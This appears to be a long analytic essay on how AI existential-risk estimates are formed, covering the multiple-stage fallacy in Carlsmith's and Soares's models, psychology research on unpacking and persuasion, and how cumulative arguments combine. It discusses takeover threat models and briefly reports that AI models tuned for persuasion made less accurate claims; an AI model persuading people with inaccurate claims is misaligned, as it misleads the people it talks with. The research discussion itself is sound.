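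A better test is whether the same person gives a lower figure when multiplying the probabilities of the premises than when judging the outcome directly. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report multiplied six premises and got 0.4%, but had expected something closer to a couple of percent. Soares, guessing quickly, got 77% from the three-premise version and 69% from the six-premise version. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports how a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, judged his six premises in 2023. Their median figures were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for all six being true was 1%.

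All three comparisons go in the direction Yudkowsky's account predicts, and in two of them the product is about a fifth of the person's or group's direct estimate. But there are only three, and one is flawed because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. The comparisons also don't show which estimate is right. A forecaster who says 1% directly and 0.2% by steps may have been too high in the direct estimate. Even multiplying the superforecasters' 0.2% by five would give only 1%, far below Soares's estimate.

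People who accept that the method gives low answers disagree about why. Soares wants models to include more alternative routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith doubts that his premises leave out much, because almost any AI takeover scenario also includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power. He thinks well under half of the risk from power-seeking AI lies outside his six premises. Even if half did, his original total would only double to about 10%, far below 77%.

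*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, agrees with Carlsmith and attributes the problem mainly to correlated judgements. Someone who thinks that technology usually advances smoothly will assign a low probability both to alignment being hard and to a bad accident growing into a takeover. If alignment then turns out to be hard, this person should doubt the assumption behind both estimates, but will probably revise only the first. The post adds that people estimate the risk from AI because others have already told them it is high. If the first three steps come true, that is evidence for the others' whole way of thinking, including the parts that a sceptic can't reproduce. Similarly, a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days should hesitate to do the same with Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated.

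The analysis cites as evidence that Carlsmith's reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. One gave 75% to the alignment premise and 95% to the disempowerment premise, while another gave 0.1% and 0.5%. The author says readers should put almost no trust in the statistical test, which treats the correlations as independent of one another when they are not. There were also only about a dozen reviewers. And a correlation between people doesn't show that any one of them conditioned badly, since the same pattern would appear if some reviewers understood the subject better than others and were right about every premise.

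A commenter who agreed with the analysis unintentionally showed how tempting the method is by using it. The commenter gave a forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, then multiplied these figures to conclude that only 8% of such models would be correct. This assumes, without saying so, that a single underestimate invalidates the total.

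### The same charge against Soares

Listing many requirements can make either outcome look unlikely. Carlsmith lists six steps to catastrophe, and Soares lists fifteen hurdles to survival. If the hurdles are independent and humanity has an 85% chance of clearing each, which sounds generous, it has a 9% chance of surviving.

Soares raises this objection himself and agrees that the hurdles are correlated, mostly through how competent humanity is. A civilisation able to clear one is probably able to clear the others, so survival is more likely than multiplying the separate chances would suggest. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

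Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to clear every hurdle, and that otherwise it has a 30% chance at each. Each hurdle taken alone then has a 37% chance of being cleared. Treating three hurdles as independent gives 5%, and treating six as independent gives about 0.3%. The correct figures are 12.4% and 10.1%, and no number of further hurdles brings the chance below 10%. This is the ceiling from the shared-premise example again, with incompetence as the premise that every route to ruin needs. (The limit is exact only if a competent humanity would clear any hurdle at all. If competence merely gave it a 95% chance at each, a long enough list would still wear the total down.)

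The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it implies that the list adds very little. Going from three hurdles to fifteen lowers the chance of survival in this example by less than three percentage points. Nearly all of Soares's confidence has to come from his judgement that humanity will handle AI badly, and he acknowledges this when he names competence as the one thing that could defeat his whole argument.

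His main evidence is the response to COVID-19, in which the US government banned private testing and took protective equipment that states had bought. In his review of Carlsmith he adds that the world failed to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even after a pandemic that he estimates cost ten trillion dollars. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling but offers another. The accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did far less damage than the pandemic, yet they provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power, probably stronger than it should have been. If governments overreact to AI in the same way, their incompetence could help. Carlsmith also points out that some of the hurdles, such as the technical difficulty of alignment, have little to do with how well governments work.

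Soares also admits that good technical solutions might make up for poor coordination, or the reverse, so his hurdles are not all strictly necessary. Ignoring ways around a stage is one of the errors on Yudkowsky's list. If several hurdles have substitutes, multiplying the probabilities of clearing each one would understate the chance of survival, even if every conditional probability were correct.

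In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist supposes that two dozen things will change once AI systems become too powerful to correct, and says that humans will never get all of them right on the first attempt. A more hopeful character asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If humans had a 95% chance of getting each change right, and the changes were independent, they would have a 29% chance of getting all twenty-four right. A 90% chance overall would require about 99.6% for each change, and few people would claim to be that sure. She compares the argument to an imagined proof that image generators can't work because they would have to get hands, birds and colour combinations right separately. The pessimist calls her question stupid and never answers it.

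One reader of the dialogue did answer that developers didn't get image generators right on the first attempt either, and could improve them over years only because a bad picture harms nobody. Another suggested looking at a developer's record, which would at least make competence something people can observe. A team that finds each problem only after it has happened will probably miss the next one too, so it deserves less trust with a major problem than a team that has foreseen every minor one.

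### The premise that Soares left out

A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares's model has no step in which the AI wins. It equates failure to align an early AGI with ruin, which assumes that a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. If the chance of failing at the hurdles is 95% but a misaligned AGI then has only a 60% chance of defeating humanity, the probability of ruin is 57%.

Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected people for science, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed some 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about three days of playing against itself. Bensinger calls this a strong hint, not proof, that the same would happen in the physical sciences. His argument also requires only one of the systems built in the first five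 years or so to be capable enough, so a failed attempt by an early one would not refute it.

These are good reasons to expect AI systems to think better than people. Whether they would also win depends on factors Carlsmith discusses at length, such as how easily a system could obtain computers, money and factories unnoticed, and whether other AI systems would help to stop it. Omitting these factors matters because estimates differ most on this step. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to the loss of human power, Carlsmith gave 40%, and Soares gave 95% when he filled in Carlsmith's six premises.

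### Choosing where to divide the problem

Carlsmith thinks an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", which a good formulation should bring out. The claim that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them has several nearly independent parts. Trump's nomination did not have such parts, and it would have been better to model it by asking directly whether he was an effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith thinks three steps are close to the minimum: people build AGI, alignment is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for different reasons.

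A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety also considers AI risk more conjunctive than disjunctive overall, and puts the chance of catastrophe at around 10%. The forecaster writes that when a sensible division into steps gives a low estimate, either the method is biased or the event really does need several things to happen, and that people should give some weight to both explanations. A large AI disaster and human extinction resulting from it look like separate steps. The forecaster also complains of social pressure to treat Soares's criticism as settling the matter.

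Soares advises writing a conjunctive case for survival next to the conjunctive case for catastrophe and trying to reconcile them. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but rejected the word "needs", since humanity might survive with two of the three. If humanity always survived with all three and had a 20% chance otherwise, its total chance would be 38%. Another of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose own premises multiplied to 30%, also wanted more attention to what success requires. Lasting safety means that no developer anywhere ever deploys a system that takes over, which is harder to imagine than one developer avoiding disaster.

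Rewording a list of steps to catastrophe as a list of ways to survive can't show how likely catastrophe is. But writing an estimate out in both forms can reveal that a person's figures contradict each other, or show where two people disagree. Carlsmith and Soares both filled in the three-premise version. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that dangerous systems will be possible by 2070, and Soares gave 85%. They gave 35% and 95% for alignment being much harder than building something that merely looks safe, and 20% and 95% for deployed systems then taking power on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith's total would rise from 4.6% to 6% if he adopted only Soares's figure for timing, to 12% if he adopted only the one for alignment, and to 22% if he adopted only the one for what misaligned systems would do after deployment.

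## Does spelling out the routes distort people's estimates?

Carlsmith's and Soares's figures are judgements, which can change with how a question divides up the possibilities, even when the facts stay the same. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with questions about marbles, cars and hospital patients. People tend to overlook possibilities that a list leaves out, so a longer list can correct an estimate that was too low. But they also tend to overestimate how likely the listed possibilities are, and some lists make an outcome seem less likely than it would without a list.

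### Routes that the list leaves out

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between betting on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people chose the first bet, although it wins 50% of the time and the second wins 52%. Most also preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which wins only 48% of the time, to the simple 50% bet. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, concluded that people's estimates for a combined event stay too close to the probability of a single part. People therefore underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen and overestimate the chance that all of them will.

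In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explain this by *anchoring*, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman expected anchoring to make people underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, where many components each have a small chance of failing. Someone who hears of ten independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a probability of 5%, may likewise guess an overall probability well below the correct 40.1%.

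Bar-Hillel's result also bears on Carlsmith's six premises. The superforecasters gave a higher figure for all six together than the product of their separate figures, and on Yudkowsky's account the separate figures are too low. But if people overestimate conjunctions, the figure for all six together may be too high. Her experiment can't settle this, because her subjects knew the chance of every draw and that the draws were independent, whereas the dispute about Carlsmith is mostly over what the figures for the premises should be.

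People who bet on marbles can at least see every way of winning. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied what happens when some of the ways are missing. They showed college students a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason accounted for. The full diagram had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups of students saw a diagram with three of the six branches removed. Since those problems now belonged under "other", the figure for "other" should have risen by the whole share that the first group had given to the missing branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how far it actually rose, and add results from professional mechanics:

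| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" in the full diagram | "Other" in the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the figure should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. The students gave most of the missing share to the battery and the fuel system, which they could see.

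The mechanics, who had about fifteen years of experience on average, moved about two fifths of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same shortened diagram moved about a sixth. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics to be almost as insensitive as the students, though the mechanics appear to have done a little better. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference could be due to chance. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

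A follow-up experiment matters more for AI risk, because the students estimated the overall chance that a car would fail to start, rather than dividing up a fixed 100 failures. Those who saw a diagram with some routes left out gave lower estimates.

Engineers, too, can overlook a shared cause of failure. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Similarly, a reader who knows only the story of an AI that escapes and seizes power may assign too little probability to other kinds of disaster. Reading about a gradual takeover or misuse could then make their estimate more accurate. A list of ways humanity could survive could equally help a pessimist who has considered only one.

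### When a name makes a route seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman also describe the opposite error. A person who judges the risk of an expedition by imagining what could go wrong will find it "exceedingly dangerous" after hearing many difficulties vividly described, however improbable each one is. Slovic and colleagues give an example from research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers drew public attention to the remote risk that newly created organisms would cause contamination, and soon regretted it. According to an account they quote, people at first praised the scientists' sense of responsibility. Speculation then took over, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. This is only one participant's account, so it is weak evidence, but experiments have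 since reproduced the basic mistake.

The leading explanation is *support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(H) is the support for a description H and s(A) the support for its alternative A, then

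judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

*Unpacking* a description means replacing it with a list of more specific possibilities that together cover the same cases. The theory holds that unpacking H generally increases its support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an AI catastrophe this century" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 8. The judged probability of catastrophe is then 2/10, or 20%. If a list of routes doubles the support for catastrophe to 4 without adding any new fact about AI, the judged probability rises to 4/12, or 33%. If someone then unpacks the other side into ways of avoiding catastrophe and doubles its support to 16, again without new facts, the judged probability falls back to 4/20, or 20%.

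Unpacking can change people's estimates by reminding them of possibilities they had forgotten, or by drawing their attention to ones they had already considered. Only a reminder is a good reason to change an estimate, but in ordinary life it is hard to tell which has happened.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found examples of both. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right part of her abdomen. Half the doctors, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also had appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease on their list. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined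 average of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. The long list probably improved the doctors' answers, since appendicitis is an obvious possibility with pain in that area.

In another study, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each of them judged the probability of only one outcome:

- death during this stay in hospital (14% on average);
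- survival of the stay but death within a year (26%);
- survival for between one and ten years (55%);
- survival for more than ten years (69%).

The man can have only one of these futures, but the averages add up to 164%. Forgetting the other outcomes is unlikely to explain this, because any doctor knows that a patient may live for five years or for fifteen. Every group also gave its outcome a higher probability than its frequency in the medical literature, so naming an outcome made the estimates worse in this case. Anyone who adds up separate estimates for several mutually exclusive routes to an AI catastrophe can make the same error, which is one way to commit the reverse multiple-stage fallacy.

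Asking about one outcome at a time was not enough to cause the physicians' mistake. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay (78%), and half judged the probability that he would die during it (21%). These add up to 99%, very close to the correct total of 100%. So a plain question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe should not by itself push the answer up or down. The inflation begins when the possibilities are divided into more than two.

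Listing possible diagnoses also affected decisions. Another 148 students considered a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned five possible diagnoses, several of them serious, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

How an author divides a list may affect readers' estimates more than how much detail it contains. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the car diagram had only small effects, but splitting one branch in two made people think it more important. An author may therefore raise readers' estimates more by splitting "loss of control" into two headings than by writing a second page about it under one. Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking in how many of 1,000 possible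 futures a route leads to disaster might help, although people can use past cases to judge the frequency of real events, and there are no past cases of AI takeover.

### Lists that lower an estimate

Support theory predicts that unpacking an event never makes it seem less likely, but later experiments showed that it can. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing atypical examples lowered the estimate, while listing typical ones had no effect.

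Their explanation is that people understand a category through its typical members. The word "disease" already brings the common fatal diseases to mind, so naming those adds nothing. An unusual example makes readers think of it instead of a typical one, and if the evidence for it is weaker, the whole category looks less probable.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested this idea on 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she is to hate "some types of pets", while others judged how likely she is to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3%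 with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one such as horses. Two other groups saw the example only in a list of words to memorise beforehand, and both averaged about 55%. An atypical example therefore had little effect unless it was part of the question.

Most people who hear "AI catastrophe" probably think of machines turning against their makers, so a list that begins with that story may barely change their estimates. If the list instead begins with an unfamiliar route, such as Sotala's half-capable systems that attack out of desperation, readers may judge the whole category by that example and become less worried. An unfamiliar route backed by strong evidence should have the opposite effect, since Sloman and colleagues also found that atypical examples raised estimates when their support was comparatively high.

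People's estimates also depend on how varied the examples are. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with a total of 1,115 people. In the simplest, 297 Italians imagined that someone had bought every ticket numbered above 50 in a 100-ticket lottery. One group rated how likely this person was to win with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets", while the other group's examples were 57, 74 and 89. The chance of winning is 50% either way. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.68 with the similar numbers and 3.98 with the scattered ones.

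The difference is small, and the researchers could not find its cause. They had expected varied examples to help people think of more possibilities. In a larger experiment, people who saw varied examples did name items from slightly more subcategories, but this didn't account for their higher estimates. In the lottery, people responded to variety even though it carried no information. Similarly, a list of AI risks that runs from engineered viruses to runaway trading systems may sound more threatening than a list of five takeover scenarios partly because of its variety. Variety is sometimes a good reason for more concern, for instance when it shows that the routes don't all depend on one premise.

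Spelling out details can also lower people's estimates. In the six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. A long description is harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, reports that even probabilities for alternatives that cover every case can add up to less than 100%. In one example, some people estimated how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others estimated the reverse. Both groups gave low figures. Few people have any evidence for either answer, and the same may often be true of questions about unprecedented technology.

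### Does a longer list of arguments persuade more?

The experiments discussed so far concern lists of ways something could happen. A list of arguments raises a further problem, because readers may count the reasons instead of weighing them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in which people who seemed to rely on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. A rule such as "a longer case is a better case" takes no effort to apply, whereas noticing that an argument is bad usually requires careful reading. The quality of the arguments should therefore make little difference to people who don't read carefully.

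People given weak evidence for a prediction can think it less likely than people given no evidence (Brown University, 2011). About a month before the 2010 US congressional elections, psychologists at Brown University, led by Philip Fernbach, ran an online experiment with 98 people from across the political spectrum. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes the design. Some participants read only that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up. Others also read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed the Republican candidate in a closely fought district in the state. This is slight evidence for a Republican victory nationally, but those who read it were less confident of one.

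Fernbach's group argued that people focus on the weak cause in front of them and forget the other causes that could produce the same result. This resembles what happened with the shortened car diagram. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) offers another explanation, that listeners assume someone trying to persuade them would have used a better argument if there had been one.

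Weak additions can also harm a strong case. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found that people who put together an offer like to include minor extras because they assume each one adds value. People who evaluate the offer tend to average its parts, so adding a minor extra to a good product makes the whole offer seem worse. By analogy, someone with three strong arguments for AI risk and seven weak ones may expect all ten to help, but a reader who averages them would be more impressed by the three alone. This is consistent with Petty and Cacioppo's result if the arguments in a list are about equally good, or if the audience is hardly reading.

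An AI system can easily supply many arguments in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that AI models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Someone can't check twenty claims during a conversation, so the number of claims can persuade them before they find out which are false. The study covered political issues, but there is no obvious reason the same wouldn't apply to arguments for AI catastrophe or AI optimism.

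### What happened when people read arguments about AI risk

AI Impacts tested its own list of arguments on the American public in 2024, in a poll it calls "small and scrappy". *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four rounds of the poll, with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated again. The first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

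In the main round, 65% of people did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average increase was about 1.3%. Even this small movement is hard to attribute to the content of the arguments. The pollsters included a control argument that they introduced as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People found it the third most compelling argument, though it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

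Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first round, the pollsters showed the arguments with counterarguments underneath, as in AI Impacts' published list, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. This comparison is between separate rounds, and the first had only 40 people, but it suggests that the same ten arguments can raise or lower readers' estimates depending on whether counterarguments are included.

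The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to develop dangerous tools. Arguments about a new kind of agent did less well. This roughly fits the idea that well-supported examples raise estimates and strange ones don't, although the poll was not designed to test that. The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the results suggested that the 5% figure it mentioned had acted as an anchor, since people's own estimates were often higher.

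Each participant read a single argument, so the poll cannot show whether ten arguments move people more than one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their beliefs, but it did not vary how many arguments they read either. The only evidence on how a list's length affects estimates of AI risk is the analogy with cars, patients and lotteries.

That analogy supports opposite predictions, depending on what people already know. Someone who has thought about one route and then reads nine others may be like the Stanford doctors, who needed the reminder about appendicitis. Someone who has known all ten for years and is asked to put a number on each may be more like the physicians in Tel Aviv. Researchers could measure how far a longer list moves people's estimates by showing them one route or ten at random. But this wouldn't show whether the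 longer list made the estimates more accurate, because the heart-attack study judged accuracy against the records of earlier patients, and there are no such records for AI catastrophe.

As a precaution that doesn't require such records, Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail, rather than one specific diagnosis against everything else. For AI, this means someone who reads ten routes to catastrophe should also spell out how each could fail to happen, and someone who reads ten survival stories should also spell out how each could end in disaster. If the estimate differs widely between the two exercises, much of it came from the wording.

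## When do several arguments for the same conclusion strengthen one another?

We combine arguments for AI catastrophe by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as with the sensor alert and the damp smell in the flooded cellar. This differs from combining routes to catastrophe, where we calculate the chance of escaping all of them. Three fairly good arguments can make an unlikely claim probable, but ten bad ones may not make it any more likely.

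Suppose a woman has a credence of 5% in some claim, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then learns of three considerations, each three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If they are independent, she should multiply her odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 27 to 19, a credence of 58.7%. If all three restate one consideration, she should multiply by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 19, or 13.6%.

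"Independent" has a particular meaning here. If the claim is true, the three considerations will tend to turn up together, and that does no harm. What matters is that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one consideration from hearing another. Without that condition, each ratio has to take account of the arguments before it:

new odds = old odds × ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first × ratio of the third, given the first two.

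Three similar arguments might each have a likelihood ratio of 3 alone, but once the first is counted, the second might have a ratio of only 1.5 and the third 1.2. Together they multiply the odds by 5.4, which raises a credence of 5% to 22.1%.

A later argument's likelihood ratio can also be higher than it would have been alone. Suppose a witness saw a burglar in a red coat, and John owns a red coat. Each clue by itself has a ratio of about 1, because it doesn't connect John to the burglary, but the two together are good evidence against him.

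Ten arguments with a ratio of 1 leave the credence at 5%, because each consideration is as likely to hold whether the claim is true or false. Ten independent arguments with a ratio of 1.2 raise it to 24.6%. Few people can tell by introspection whether an argument deserves 1 or 1.2, and because the ratios multiply, so do the errors. Someone who assigns 1.2 to arguments that deserve 1 inflates the odds sixfold with ten arguments and thirty-eightfold with twenty. If the list instead contains independent routes to the outcome, exaggerating each route's probability by a fifth inflates the total probability by at most a fifth.

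The likelihood ratios of arguments against the claim belong in the same product. An argument with a ratio of 1/3 cancels one with a ratio of 3, so readers can't get a final credence from a list of only supporting arguments, even if those arguments strengthen one another.

### Ten leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion debated this question long before anyone wrote lists of AI risks. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), Antony Flew criticised believers who admitted that the traditional proofs of God's existence fail as proofs but still called them pointers. He argued that a failed proof points to nothing, and that if one leaky bucket won't hold water, ten won't either. Defenders of Christianity still have to answer this objection. Koffarnus lists it as one of two main objections to cumulative cases, which rest on many arguments together.

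Richard Swinburne, the best-known author of such a case, answered in *The Existence of God* (1979) that ten leaky buckets will hold water if they are jammed together so that solid parts of each cover the holes in its neighbours. In a passage quoted in Apologetics315's (2009) review of the second edition, he complains that philosophers treat the arguments "in isolation from each other". *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism* (exapologist, 2007) explains that Swinburne accepts that none of them is a sound deductive proof. He calls an argument *C-inductive* if it raises the probability of its conclusion at all, and *P-inductive* if it makes the conclusion more probable than not. He claims that several C-inductive arguments for God add up to a P-inductive one. The arithmetic above shows that this is possible in principle, since three arguments that would each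 put the woman's probability at 13.6% on their own raise it above 50% together.

Swinburne compares the method to a detective's. John's fingerprints are on a burgled safe, he has a lot of money hidden at home, and somebody saw him near the building that night. He may have repaired the safe last week, won the money at cards, and been near the building because he lives in the next street. Each explanation is believable, but they are unrelated, and John is innocent only if all three clues have innocent explanations.

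Flew is right about arguments whose conclusions don't follow, and about those whose premises would be just as likely to hold if the conclusion were false. These arguments have a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten of them give no more support than one. Swinburne is right that an argument can fail as a proof and still support its conclusion, as a fingerprint can be evidence of who robbed a safe without proving it. McGrew and DePoe, in *Natural Theology and the Uses of Argument*, also find a positive role for "weak" arguments within cumulative cases. But Swinburne's leaky buckets hold water together only if their holes are in different places, and ten arguments that share the same flaw support the conclusion no better than one.

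In *Arguing About Gods* (2006), the philosopher Graham Oppy considers arguments meant as proofs. Someone with several valid arguments for God can combine them into one disjunctive argument, whose premise is that at least one of the original sets of premises is true. Oppy argues that this need not be an improvement. If every original argument has a false premise, the combined argument has a false premise too, and if one of the originals is good, the others are unnecessary.

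That is correct about the arguments, but a reader usually doesn't know which of them are good. If she thinks that each of two valid arguments has a 30% chance of having only true premises, and the chances are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one does, so the conclusion must be at least 51% probable. She can also reason from the conclusion back to the premises. The premises of a valid argument can't be more probable together than its conclusion, so if she is confident that the conclusion is only 5% probable, she has to give each set of premises 5% or less. A sceptic who finds every premise on a list fairly plausible and the conclusion absurd has to change one judgement or the other.

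### When agreement is an illusion

Scientists face a similar problem when several imperfect models give the same answer. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) pointed out that every model of a population simplifies, so any one result may come from the simplification. He recommended building several models that share a biological core but simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably comes from the core. Levins called such a result robust and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One example is the result that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions.

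Agreement between models strengthens a conclusion only if their false assumptions are independent. William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a case where they weren't. Biologists had built a series of models to find out whether natural selection acts on whole groups of animals as well as on individuals, and the models mostly agreed that the effect was negligible. Michael Wade then found that the models shared several assumptions that worked against group selection, so their agreement reflected how biologists had built them. One assumption was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before forming new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups that selection would need. In Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, selection among groups had large effects.

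Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) raised a more basic objection in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. If several models all imply a result, and at least one of them is known to be true, the result is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing about the world. The objection still allows agreement to count as evidence, provided there is some account of when the models would have disagreed if the result were false.

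In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that a new line of evidence helps if it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier lines left open. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. One explanation was that the particles were alive, and testing pollen from more species could not have ruled this out. Brown ruled it out when he saw the same motion in powdered glass and rock, which aren't alive. Other explanations, such as currents in the water, needed different tests.

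Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that more varied evidence can confirm a claim less when people are unsure whether their instruments work. For example, a homeowner uses cheap moisture sensors to detect flooding in her cellar. Each has a 20% chance of working perfectly, and a broken one sends an alert at random on one day in ten. She initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the cellar is flooded, and then she receives two alerts.

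- If they come from two different sensors, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.28/0.08 = 3.5. The combined ratio is 12.25, and her credence rises to 39%.
- If they come from the same sensor on successive days, the ratio is 0.208/0.008 = 26, and her credence rises to 58%.

A broken sensor would rarely send two alerts in a row, so she can infer from the repetition that this one probably works. With two sensors, she has to worry about each separately. In this simple version of the model, let *r* be the chance that a sensor works and *a* the chance that a broken one sends an alert. Two alerts from one sensor are then stronger evidence than one alert from each of two sensors whenever (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is greater than one half.

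The result depends on how the sensors fail. Suppose instead that one in ten broken sensors is stuck on "wet" and the other broken ones never send an alert. A second alert from the same sensor then adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 3.5 and the credence at 16%, while alerts from two different sensors still raise the credence to 39%. Repeated readings from one sensor help against random error, but a different sensor is needed to guard against an error that recurs.

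### Ngo's six arguments, sorted

Richard Ngo's arguments for the importance of AI safety look less varied when sorted by what they assume. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he notes that most of them originate from or build on the argument that maximisers are dangerous, especially the two that follow it in his list.

| Premise | Arguments that need it |
|---|---|
| AI changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did | All six |
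| AI systems have goals that people didn't intend and can't correct | Maximisers, target loading, prosaic alignment, the strong version of large impacts |
| AI improves too fast for people to notice and fix mistakes | Maximisers |
| Competition punishes careful developers | Prosaic alignment |
| People and institutions can't be trusted with enormous power | Human safety, most of misuse |

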